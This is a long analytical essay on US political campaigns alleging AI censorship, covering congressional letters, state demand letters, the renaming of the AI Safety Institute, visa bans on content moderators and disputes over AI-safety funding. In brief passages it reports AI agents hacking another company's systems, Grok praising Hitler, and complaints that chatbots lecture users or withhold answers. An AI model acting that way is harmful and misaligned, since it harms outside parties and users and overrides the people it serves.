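On 13 March 2025 Jim Jordan wrote to sixteen companies about the Biden administration's alleged pressure on AI developers. He asked for their communications with the administration about content moderation and suppression. According to Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*, the request covered five years and included discussions of "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination".

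The sixteen were exactly the companies that had signed the White House commitments. That probably explains why Elon Musk's xAI, which had not signed, did not get a letter.

Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* and Engadget both wrongly called the letters subpoenas. The committee's announcement, which the Benton Institute reproduced as *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, says that Jordan "sent letters". The House Judiciary Committee's *Letters*, a list of its correspondence, lists the sixteen as letters asking for information, while many other entries include the word "subpoena". The difference matters because a company can safely decline a request but not a subpoena.

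The mistake was easy to make because Jordan had subpoenaed Google's parent company, Alphabet, a week earlier over its dealings with the Biden administration. Semafor reported that he gave Alphabet until 28 March to respond. On 26 February he had also sent subpoenas about foreign censorship to eight companies, five of which then received the AI letters. Alphabet therefore received three demands from Jordan on overlapping subjects in just over two weeks, and compliance was voluntary only for the one about AI.

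By late 2026, the letters had led to no public document in which a Biden official asked an AI company to suppress a point of view. The committee's list, which runs to 22 July 2026, shows no subpoena or further letter about Biden-era pressure on AI companies. By contrast, the committee wrote to eight health insurers about fraud in December 2025 and subpoenaed all eight of them eight weeks later. The AI companies may have handed over what Jordan wanted, making subpoenas unnecessary, but the committee would then probably have published anything incriminating, as it did with the messages from Facebook.

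In September 2025, in response to the subpoena, Alphabet told Jordan that senior Biden officials had repeatedly pressed it about Covid videos that did not break YouTube's rules. Its account supported the committee's older case about social media but added nothing about AI.

Jordan had meanwhile turned his attention to foreign regulation. OpenAI did receive a subpoena, on 5 November 2025, but it concerned the company's dealings with foreign governments, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI's CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025). Jordan worried that rules in the European Union, Britain and Brazil would limit what Americans could say on AI services. In February 2026 the committee's *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026) announced a report that used companies' internal documents and covered more than 100 closed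 meetings since 2020. The next month Jordan reminded ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI, that the subpoenas still applied. By then companies had produced thousands of documents on the subject, according to *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026).

European regulators are a more promising subject for such an inquiry because they openly claim power over platforms and can impose large fines. *Censorship's Next Frontier* had warned against copying European AI rules, so Jordan had not abandoned the report, but he was no longer pursuing its central claim that American officials had coerced AI developers.

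### Hageman's bill

On 11 June 2026 Hageman introduced the Preventing AI Censorship Act, which would let citizens sue federal employees who interfere with AI because of the views it expresses. Her office's announcement, *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026), cites the December 2024 report and states as a finding that the Biden administration had been "coercing developers to suppress content". The bill went to the House Judiciary Committee the same day, according to the legislation tracker wtfvote.us.

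The bill applies to a federal employee who coerces, compels, directs, induces or encourages an AI provider to do any of four things:

- suppress or alter a model's output because of its viewpoint, ideology or religious belief
- change training data, the model or its settings in order to filter expression by viewpoint
- refuse or degrade a person's access because of their politics
- collect or disclose information about a person's prompts in order to monitor or punish lawful expression

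Such a law would fill a gap, because the 1871 statute that lets people sue state and local officials for violating their constitutional rights has no general equivalent for federal officials. Hageman had tried to fill part of this gap before. Her office's *Hageman Introduces the Standing to Challenge Government Censorship Act* (2024) describes a bill she introduced in July 2024, a month after the Supreme Court decided *Murthy v. Missouri*, to solve the problem of standing in that case.

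Congress can create a right to sue, but it cannot waive the requirement that plaintiffs show the defendant injured them. Showing this would be even harder with a chatbot than with Facebook. Jill Hines at least knew which of her posts had disappeared. A user who gets a slanted answer would have to show that an official caused the slant, and even researchers struggle to trace a slant to its source.

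The bill's most doubtful feature is its use of the word "encourage". The Fifth Circuit had objected only to "significant" encouragement, and the *Murthy* settlement, signed less than three months before Hageman's bill, left health officials free to criticise posts. Under her bill, an official who urged a developer to stop its chatbot from praising a terrorist group might have to defend a lawsuit. Some people would accept that to keep government away from AI, but the bill would also make officials wary of reporting genuine errors.

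The bill is in one respect more careful than the report it cites, which calls the AI Safety Institute a gatekeeper for censorship. All four kinds of conduct that the bill prohibits concern a person's views or lawful expression. Testing whether a model can help to build a weapon is not among them, so the institute's work with OpenAI and Anthropic would have been lawful under the bill.

Hageman's other AI bill is harder to reconcile with her 2026 bill. In September 2025 she introduced *H.R. 5315* (2025), which would forbid federal agencies to buy language models that do not follow "unbiased AI principles". Her office connected it with Trump's order on "woke AI", which requires agencies to buy only models that are truthful, objective and free of ideological manipulation such as "DEI agendas" (diversity, equity and inclusion). A government may choose what it buys and can reasonably want an accurate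 product, but a developer that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to adjust one model for everybody than to maintain two. An official who told the developer to remove a progressive slant to qualify would be encouraging it to alter its output because of ideology, and the plain wording of the 2026 bill could make that official liable.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, prefers disclosure and suggests requiring officials to publish their relevant communications with AI platforms, except for classified and private information. It also mentions the JAWBONE Act, which Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, have introduced to address the same problem. Publication would let users learn of pressure in time to sue over it. It would also treat officials of both parties alike, and no court would have to decide what counts as an ideology.

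### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta over their chatbots' answers to a request to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism". His office had brought the *Murthy* case under his predecessor, Eric Schmitt, so the letters gave critics of the campaign their best example of inconsistency.

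The Missouri Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump* that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini had put Trump last in a ranking of presidents. It did not say this of Microsoft's Copilot, though it accused all four of giving misleading answers. Bailey thought the ranking ignored Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem and his part in the Abraham Accords, the agreements between Israel and several Arab states. Those are fair points about Trump's record, but a ranking of presidents is an opinion, and someone who gave more weight to other parts of the record could honestly reach a different one.

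Bailey demanded internal records on how the companies selected or censored what went into their models. He said they might have broken Missouri's consumer protection law and might lose the federal "safe harbor" of Section 230. Missouri had treated the Biden White House's review of Section 230 as evidence of coercion. Bailey's office said his letters continued the work of the *Murthy* case.

By the Fifth Circuit's test, the letters look more coercive than much of what Missouri complained about. Bailey accused the companies of "propaganda", mentioned legal consequences, and could enforce the law he cited. The judges had found less than that in the FBI's messages.

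Bailey had a possible defence, because states may punish false advertising, and a company deceives its customers if it promises neutral answers while secretly training its chatbot to favour one party. But Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that the power to enforce consumer law does not entitle an attorney general to use the threat of enforcement to change a product's answers about Trump. She and Evelyn Douek of Stanford thought the Supreme Court's ruling in *NRA v. Vullo* gave the companies a strong legal basis for resisting.

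Douek doubted that the purpose was to win in court. Such demands can turn up embarrassing emails, which an official can publish to shame a company into changing its policies. Platformer compared the method to Jordan's, but it went too far in calling Bailey's pressure "near-identical" to that in *Murthy*. The White House had pressed Facebook for months, mostly in private, to act against other people's posts, while Bailey wrote openly about the companies' own products. That openness counts in his favour because the companies and the public could at least see what he was asking for.

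Anyone who thinks officials should not press developers over a chatbot's political answers has to object to Bailey's letters as well. Jordan and Hageman did not write those letters, and Bailey's conduct does not make their claims about the Biden administration false. But Hageman's bill would not have stopped him, because it covers only federal employees. Bailey did not write to xAI, although its chatbot, Grok, had just been praising Hitler. That omission is hard to explain if his concern was antisemitism.

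## The renamed AI Safety Institute and the visa limits on content moderators

Within hours of returning to office on 20 January 2025, Donald Trump signed an order that officially adopted the critics' account of the Biden years. *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship* (2025), published in the Federal Register, states as fact that the previous administration censored Americans, often by coercing social media companies. The Supreme Court had declined to decide that question seven months earlier, in *Murthy v. Missouri*.

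Trump had already issued an order on online censorship in 2020, after Twitter attached a fact-check to his post about postal voting. In that order he condemned the platforms' "selective censorship" and told agencies to review it, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) in a later case about visas. In 2025 he blamed the government for censorship instead of the platforms.

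The order's commands were milder than its accusations. Trump forbade federal employees to use their positions or public money to restrict Americans' speech unconstitutionally, which the Constitution already prohibited. He also told the Attorney General to investigate the previous four years and recommend remedies. In *What Does an Executive Action Add to the First Amendment?*, published in The Daily Signal, Fitzhenry (2025) thought it unhealthy that a president had to give such an instruction, but saw the order as an attempt to right a wrong that the Supreme Court had refused to address.

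That was a reasonable aim, given what Facebook's internal messages had shown. But nobody can enforce the order in court, so it gave a user in Jill Hines's position nothing new. The period under investigation also began in January 2021, which left out the 2020 election, when the Election Integrity Partnership consulted CISA, then led by a Trump appointee.

### The State Department's office

In April 2025 the State Department closed its office for tracking foreign disinformation. The office was the successor to the Global Engagement Center, which Congress had voted to defund at the end of 2024. According to Type Investigations, Darren Beattie, the acting under secretary for public diplomacy, called the staff to a meeting at half an hour's notice and told them their jobs were gone. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, then announced in a video interview with Benz that the department had "ended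 government-sponsored censorship".

Critics had some grounds for disliking the old centre, which had sent reports to the Election Integrity Partnership and paid for the game Cat Park. Neither action shows that the centre got an American's post taken down, and it worked mainly on foreign propaganda. That summer somebody used AI to impersonate Rubio in messages to lawmakers and diplomats. A former employee told Type Investigations that the department's staff who had worked on such fakes had lost their jobs months earlier.

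Trump's order does not mention AI. The charge of censorship reached federal AI policy by another route, through the Commerce Department.

### New instructions and a new name

In early 2025 it was unclear whether the AI Safety Institute would survive. In February, Fortune (2025) reported fears of cuts there. It also noted that Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, had praised the AI scientists at NIST, the institute's parent agency, during his confirmation hearing.

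The first documented change concerned the institute's outside partners. In 2023 NIST had set up a consortium of more than 280 organisations to help develop ways of measuring AI systems. In March 2025 it issued a new version of the research agreement that members sign. *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, EMEA Tribune's reprint of a report by the technology magazine WIRED, compares the two versions. NIST deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It also dropped the tasks of developing tools to trace where content came from and labelling content made by AI. In their place it asked members to give priority to "reducing ideological bias".

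The two deleted tasks were the part of the institute's work closest to the dispute over social media, and House Republicans had distrusted the marking of AI-made pictures. But a tool that traces the origin of a recording can also expose someone impersonating the Secretary of State. The new priority, ideological bias, is harder to reconcile with the complaint about censorship, because researchers who work on it have to decide which answers are biased. NIST was still interested in models' answers about politics, but wanted people to look for different faults in them.

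On 3 June 2025 Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had long been used as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". His complaint is the clearest sign that the critics' charge had reached the top of the department.

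Lutnick gave no example of either. The institute's agreements with developers had been voluntary, so it had never had the power to limit an innovator. He also objected to the use of national security as a pretext, yet the rest of his statement made national security the centre's main business. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead tests of AI abilities that might threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The old institute had run tests of this kind, and FedScoop concluded that the body's primary role was more or less the same.

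The duties Lutnick added included examining foreign models for hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence", and representing the United States abroad against what the department called burdensome regulation. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It tested the models' security and also reported that they repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. That is useful to know about models that many Americans can download. But the evaluation was also a government test of models' political answers, which the institute's published reports of 2024 had not included.

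The consortium also dropped the word "safety" from its name in May 2026, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Existing members had to sign an amendment to stay. The consortium's subjects changed less than its name. The American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium* (2026) lists groups on chemical and biological security, evaluation methods, and bias and other limitations in generative AI.

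The American administration might have made this shift even without the theory of censorship, though Lutnick would then have had no reason to mention censorship. In February 2025 Britain renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and Fortune reported that it would no longer deal with bias or the spread of disinformation by AI. Britain's Labour government had no stake in the American dispute over the Twitter Files. Governments were competing for AI investment and had become more interested in military and criminal uses of the technology.

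### NIST's framework and the order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which told NIST to revise its AI risk framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". Much of NIST's writing on misinformation was in the framework's companion profile on generative AI, which House staff had quoted seven months earlier as evidence of censorship.

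The instruction directly addressed the House staff's complaint, but its practical effect is probably small. The framework is voluntary, so deleting a reference does not release any company from a duty, and developers may still check their chatbots for false claims about voting. Some developers will lose advice they wanted. The profile lists falsehoods that a chatbot makes up by itself as a separate risk, and the plan did not tell NIST to remove that risk.

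Elsewhere in the plan, the White House asked for more of the work that its allies were calling a cover for censorship. It wanted CAISI to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks and federal money for research on understanding and controlling AI systems. Researchers who study loss of control had been asking for both. *Censorship's Next Frontier* blurred the distinction between rules about a model's opinions and tests of its dangerous abilities. The administration had in effect accepted that distinction, though it avoided the word "safety" when describing the tests.

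Trump addressed the opinions of AI models the same day, in an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. As an example of the problem, he cited a model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, clearly a reference to Google's Gemini. The order required language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful, which includes prioritising historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty, and to be politically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

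The order is more moderate than its title. It applies only to federal purchases, and a buyer can ask for accurate pictures of the Founding Fathers without censoring anyone. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". He told officials to let companies comply by disclosing information such as a model's hidden instructions and test results, without handing over the model itself. That resembles the disclosure that Ball and Hackemann recommend, although they count the order as an example of political pressure on developers.

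But somebody in the government still has to decide whether an answer about race or sex is neutral. Contracts under the order must require the company to pay for removing its model if the agency cancels for non-compliance. NIST's suggestions about misinformation carried no penalty. If advice that companies could ignore was coercive, as House staff argued in 2024, then a contract term with a financial penalty is more coercive. A conservative can answer that the order pushes models towards neutrality, while the Biden administration pushed them towards a party line, but people who write such rules usually believe their own are neutral.

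### From foreign officials to content moderators

The visa measures went much further than anything at NIST because they affected individuals. They grew out of another January 2025 order, in which Trump asked several departments to recommend action against foreigners who undermine Americans' constitutional rights, including free speech.

Rubio relied on a law that lets the Secretary of State exclude a foreigner whose presence could seriously harm American foreign policy. The law generally bars exclusion for statements that would be lawful in the United States. The Secretary can override that rule only by personally deciding that someone's admission would compromise a compelling foreign-policy interest, and he must then notify committees of Congress. A parallel provision covers deporting people who already live in the country.

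On 28 May 2025 Rubio announced that he would restrict visas for foreign officials who censored Americans. The internal memo behind the announcement was broader, covering anyone "responsible for, or complicit in" censorship, as well as their immediate families. But its examples were all things that governments do: threatening to arrest people for posts on American platforms, fining the platforms, detaining their employees, or demanding users' private data. When the memo became public during the later lawsuit, a lawyer for the researchers said that it underscored the policy's "unbounded scope" (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Knight Institute Says State Department Memo Confirms Unbounded Scope*). The word "complicit" gives that reading some support, but the examples suggest a narrower policy aimed at people with government power. So does the policy's first use, in July 2025, when Rubio revoked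 the visas of a Brazilian Supreme Court justice and several colleagues, since judges, unlike researchers, can order platforms to remove posts.

The policy changed on 2 December 2025, when the department sent a cable to its consulates. The government has acknowledged the cable but never released it, so its wording comes from news reports. NPR, which obtained a copy, reported that consular officers were to "thoroughly explore" applicants' work histories by checking their CVs, LinkedIn profiles and media appearances for work on misinformation, fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, and trust and safety (Michigan Public, 2025). If officers found that an applicant had been complicit in censorship, they were to pursue a finding that the person was ineligible.

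News On AIR's *US tightens H-1B visa screening on content moderation work* (2025) reports that the instructions applied to all visas, but that officers were to take particular care with the H-1B, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Dept. of State announces expanded screening* says officers were also to check the CVs of H-1B applicants' family members.

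The jobs listed in the cable involve far more than political disputes. Trust and safety staff remove child abuse images and close fraudulent accounts, and a compliance officer may work mainly on preventing money laundering. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump's Visa Ban on Content Moderators Aids America's Adversaries* (2025) argued that the policy would make work easier for Russian, Iranian and Chinese propagandists. A supporter of the cable could correctly say that platforms did remove lawful posts, that employees carried out the removals, and that nobody is entitled to an American visa. In principle a visa officer could distinguish a fraud investigator from somebody who deleted posts about vaccines, but a LinkedIn profile seldom contains enough detail to do so.

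### The five bans

On 5 December the European Commission fined X about $140 million for breaking transparency rules. Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. On 23 December he announced that he had barred five Europeans who, he said, had led efforts to coerce American platforms into suppressing views they opposed:

- Thierry Breton, a former European Commissioner, who in 2024 had warned Elon Musk by letter that X would face penalties if it did not curb illegal content
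- Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which reports on hate and disinformation and presses platforms and advertisers to act
- Clare Melford, head of the Global Disinformation Index, which had published ratings of news sites for their risk of disinformation
- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German non-profit that helps people who have suffered online abuse to get posts removed

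Breton fits Rubio's description best, because he held public office when he wrote to Musk. The other four had no power to punish a platform, though conservatives had grounds for disliking some of their work. The Biden White House had used Ahmed's list of twelve anti-vaccine campaigners to press Facebook, and a bad rating from Melford's group could lead advertisers to leave a website. But an advertiser who leaves over a rating is making its own choice, and Americans on the left and right organise boycotts of this kind against companies.

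The bans also hit targets of the earlier campaign. Congress had begun investigating Melford's group in April 2023. She told Type Investigations that receiving a subpoena "can be financially crippling—and that's the point." Rubio called the five "agents of the censorship-industrial complex".

Ahmed's case was the most serious, because he was living in the United States as a lawful permanent resident. Rubio had declared him deportable on 19 December without warning him. Ahmed sued, and early on Christmas Day a federal judge in Manhattan, Vernon Broderick, temporarily barred officials from arresting or detaining him, as JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025) reports.

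The administration's own search for European censorship found little. Type Investigations quotes a former official who said that Vice President JD Vance asked a State Department team in spring 2025 for examples of platforms censoring speech in Germany, France, Ireland and Britain. The team found fewer than ten cases of posts removed from X, all connected with police investigations of violent extremism. Vance has denied ordering such a report. The result makes the bans look less like a response to documented harm, but it does not show that European law has no effect on speech, because such a narrow search could easily have missed posts that platforms removed quietly to avoid a fine.

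### The researchers' lawsuit

On 9 March 2026 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group with about 500 members in 47 countries, sued Rubio and two other cabinet members. Ahmed's and Melford's organisations both belong to it. In its complaint, the coalition argued that the policy's central phrase, "censoring Americans", is vague and even incoherent when officials apply it to private people, since the First Amendment forbids only government censorship (Coalition for Independent Technology Research, 2026). That is probably too strong, because people have long used "censor" for publishers and broadcasters. But the phrase is too vague a test for who may enter a country, because applicants can't tell whether it applies to them.

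At a hearing on 13 May, the government's lawyer interpreted the policy more narrowly, saying that it applied only to people involved with a foreign government's censorship and that someone who merely advocated content moderation had "nothing to fear". The coalition's lawyer replied that the five had not been working for foreign governments, according to Poynter (2026). When the judge, James Boasberg, asked how the five bans fitted this interpretation, the government's lawyer said that he lacked the full records and that it would be unfair to judge the policy by those cases.

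Boasberg suspended the policy on 14 July. He accepted that the government may act against foreign officials who use state power to silence Americans, and he put the Brazilian case in that category. But he found that most known uses of the policy concerned reports, ratings, petitions and advocacy, with no link to state power. The policy also burdened only one side of the debate over content moderation, since foreigners who wanted less moderation had no comparable reason to worry. He concluded that the coalition would probably prove viewpoint discrimination, which the First Amendment almost never allows.

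The coalition succeeded on standing, where the plaintiffs in *Murthy* had failed. Boasberg relied on a 2019 census case that Justice Samuel Alito had cited in support of Jill Hines's standing, in which the Supreme Court let New York sue over the predictable reactions of other people. The harm was easier to link to officials here than in *Murthy*, where the platforms stood between the officials and the users and had their own reasons for removing posts. Rubio had publicly told people who did this work to "reverse course", and researchers described doing so. Some had taken their names off the coalition's reports and website, and others had stayed away from its 2025 meeting in Berlin for fear of not getting back into the United States. The coalition had stopped holding American events and was splitting its annual meeting in two, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars.

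The ruling has weak points. Boasberg relied on NPR's report of the cable rather than the cable itself, and he was deciding only what the coalition would probably prove. Higher courts often defer to presidents on immigration, and the government argued that he should too. He answered that the policy also applied to people already living in the country and burdened an American organisation's own speech, and that it would probably fail even under a more lenient test.

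He suspended the policy but expressly did not decide whether any named person could be kept out or deported, so Type Investigations goes too far when it says he blocked the five bans. The exact scope of his order was still disputed afterwards. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), a page kept by one of the legal groups behind the lawsuit, lists further arguments over a request to clarify the order.

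### Did the visa policy cover AI companies?

Read literally, the cable covers many people at AI companies. It lists trust and safety, content moderation and compliance, without limiting these jobs to social media. According to NPR, it singled out H-1B applicants because many had worked in "the tech sector, including in social media or financial services companies". Chatbot developers are part of that sector and hire skilled foreigners. Someone who writes a chatbot's rules on election questions does content moderation, even if the job isn't called that, and someone who helps the chatbot meet European rules works in compliance.

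People who test whether a model can design a virus or escape its operators' control do none of the listed jobs. They may still have reason to be nervous, because developers use "safety" for both this testing and content moderation, and a visa officer skimming CVs might not know the difference.

There is much less evidence of an actual effect on AI companies. None of the five Europeans or the Brazilian judges worked for one, and the people Boasberg cited as being at risk came from platforms, research and advocacy. The coalition's director, Brandi Geurkink, said in a statement released by the Knight First Amendment Institute that the policy would leave the public without independent information about the effects of AI. Her fear is reasonable for the coalition's members, some of whom study AI products, but it does not show that an AI developer's staff lost visas. Visa refusals are private, and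 companies that rely on the State Department for staff visas have little reason to publicise them.

### Access before release

In June 2026 Trump signed an order providing for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. The framework resembled what House Republicans had called a gatekeeper for censorship. The AI Safety Institute's 2024 agreements had also provided for early access.

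On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, a year after Lutnick had promised to free innovators from "censorship and regulations". The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Trump's order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare, a legal publication, argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) that a licensing system now existed in practice.

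Since the renaming, the administration has publicly justified testing models on security grounds, with the Commerce Department citing hacking and biological and chemical weapons at the time. That case had grown stronger by 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted a model called Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but a less certain gain in finding them. Security alone gives officials a reason to examine such a model before criminals do, whatever its politics.

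The administration used the charge of censorship to rename an institute and rewrite its partners' instructions, but when models became more dangerous, it wanted earlier access to them than ever. This is the best evidence that the charge did not determine federal AI policy. In September 2026 the administration also obtained voluntary commitments from developers, and Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. David Sacks had attacked a similar idea, placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, as a route to censorship.

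The House staff's worry still applies, and it fits the new arrangement better than the old one. Officials who have a model for 30 days can test whether it will help with a nerve agent, and also how it ranks the last five presidents. Since July 2025 they have had a written standard of ideological neutrality to compare its answers with. They have also shown that they can take a product off the market, so a developer might well adjust a political answer after a casual remark from one of them, even without a threat. Eugene Volokh had the same worry about regular channels between officials and platforms.

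None of this is evidence that officials have used early access as a way to police opinions. Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals and would be an odd tool for policing opinions. But the Biden administration's tests weren't evidence of such policing either, and outsiders could at least read the institute's published reports on them. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration was refusing in early November 2026 to disclose how its own framework worked.

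## David Sacks and the charge that AI safety is a funded network

Private groups had long called for government testing of AI models, but they got little credit when the Trump administration took up the idea in 2026. By then David Sacks, the investor Trump had appointed as his AI adviser, had been attacking them for months. He said a few rich donors had paid for what looked like a broad movement. He and others later combined this complaint with the older one about censorship.

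### Weiss-Blatt's map

Most of the donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how their time and money can do the most good. Scribner (2026) writes in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the movement grew in the 2010s around causes such as malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. Some members came to believe that protecting future generations from catastrophe mattered most, and began to fund work on AI. The movement's reputation suffered badly when its best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, went to prison for fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX.

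Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, has spent years mapping what she calls the "AI existential risk" ecosystem. Her map shows hundreds of university labs, non-profits and blogs, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). She traces much of their money to Bankman-Fried, Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook, Jaan Tallinn of Skype and Vitalik Buterin, creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), gave by far the most.

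Weiss-Blatt estimates that these donors have given a cumulative total of more than $1 billion. Several of the large funders publish their grants, so outsiders can redo much of the calculation. But some recipients make grants themselves, so the same dollar can be counted twice.

The total covers efforts to "study or mitigate" the risk that AI destroys humanity, a category broad enough to include both a campaign to ban advanced models and an engineer's research into why a model deceives its users. Open Philanthropy has paid for technical research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Scribner mentions a reported gift of $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Any total that includes that gift counts money for the future maker of ChatGPT as money for opposing AI.

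The map is good evidence that a few people pay for much of the field. This is a weakness, because a group that depends on one foundation may hesitate to criticise it, and many groups would shrink if Moskovitz lost interest. The concentration is also public knowledge. A scholarly chapter by Campos and Schiff, *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, likewise calls the funders a "philanthropic ecosystem", and Siméon Campos founded an AI safety group himself.

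It is harder to establish whether the donors direct the groups. Weiss-Blatt says the ecosystem is a top-down movement, not a grassroots one. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a popular blog on effective altruism, told Roytburg that it was "more fragmented and less sinister" than that. Settling the question would take evidence that a funder told its grantees what to say, or dropped those who said something else, and a list of grants doesn't show that.

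Weiss-Blatt, from whom Sacks took his figures, did not come out of the campaign against disinformation research and has a separate grievance. She writes for Techdirt, whose editor dismissed the idea of a censorship-industrial complex in Masnick (2026), *The Censorship Industrial Complex Didn't Exist Until The People Who Invented It*. In Weiss-Blatt (2026), *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, she objected that a documentary about AI gave alarmists equal time, which "legitimizes misinformation". A disinformation researcher might make the same objection, and many of Sacks's allies distrust the concept of misinformation.

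### Anthropic and regulatory capture

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of what AI was becoming. Sacks replied on X that the company was spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped to its own commercial advantage. He blamed Anthropic for a wave of state AI bills that he thought would hurt start-ups. Marc Andreessen had made much the same argument about large AI developers in 2023.

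Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that SB 53, the California law his company had supported, exempted developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue. This is a good reply on the point about start-ups, since a company trying to crush small rivals would be unlikely to support exempting them. It doesn't fully answer the charge. Anthropic sells itself as the careful developer and gains if governments and customers put more weight on safety, so Amodei could profit from his warnings even if he believes them.

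*What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026) quotes a post in which Sacks also alleged a much larger aim, "Global AI Governance", which he described as a power grab by bureaucrats and "globalist institutions". This is hard to reconcile with the first charge, because a company that wants to protect its market would want rules it can influence, and an international regulator might be much harder to influence than a state legislature.

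### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

The following month Sacks argued that the donors' money had produced Americans' distrust of AI. He called the network the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and cited Weiss-Blatt's research. The name resembles "censorship-industrial complex", though so many people have adapted Eisenhower's phrase that the resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing.

Sacks cited a poll as proof that the money had worked. In China, 83 per cent of people thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent in the United States, and he attributed the gap to "propaganda money". But the two countries differ in many other ways. The Chinese government promotes AI and controls the press, so Chinese opinion is a poor baseline for what people think without manipulation. To support his claim, Sacks would have needed evidence that Americans who had seen the funded material trusted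 AI less than similar people who had not.

Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed "unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. Adelstein replied that most people worried about cheating, bias and losing their jobs rather than the dangers the billionaires talked about. He added that a risk does not become less serious because some rich people believe in it.

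His point about public opinion has held up less well. By September 2026, a Politico poll had found that 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). Sacks could credit the propaganda for this, but people had ample reason to worry without Moskovitz's influence. Two months earlier, AI agents made by OpenAI had hacked into another company's systems, and the heads of the AI companies were themselves warning of disaster.

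A more basic problem with connecting this charge to censorship is that Sacks was accusing the donors of paying to persuade people, which is speech. Conservatives have generally defended the right of rich people and companies to spend money on political argument. The AI industry uses that right too. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts to industry-affiliated political groups before the 2026 midterms. The givers included both Andreessen and Anthropic, so not all the money came from people who want more regulation.

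### "Safety" and "misinformation"

The clearest example of someone applying the earlier argument to AI safety is Jordan Schachtel, who publishes the newsletter The Dossier and fiercely criticized Covid restrictions. In *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence*, he called AI safety a smokescreen for political censorship and wrote that "'safety' is doing the same work here that 'misinformation' did during the covid era".

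Schachtel began with Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI warning that it was moving too fast. He said that nobody could measure whether their safeguards would stop a runaway AI, but users could see a chatbot that lectured them or held back on climate change, transgender issues, voter identification and election integrity. He concluded that the real function of the safeguards was to control opinion.

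The comparison with Covid has some merit. Platforms did remove defensible claims about the virus as misinformation, and a political rule could similarly be presented as "safety" because the word is so broad.

Schachtel's evidence for the rest is thin. He described only one test, Elon Musk's yes-or-no question about whether a chatbot would misgender Caitlyn Jenner to stop a nuclear apocalypse, and gave no dates or transcripts. It is a fair test of whether a model puts etiquette above millions of lives, but a single famous question is weak evidence of how a model handles politics in general. Anthropic's models scored about the same as Musk's Grok on Anthropic's own larger test of even-handedness.

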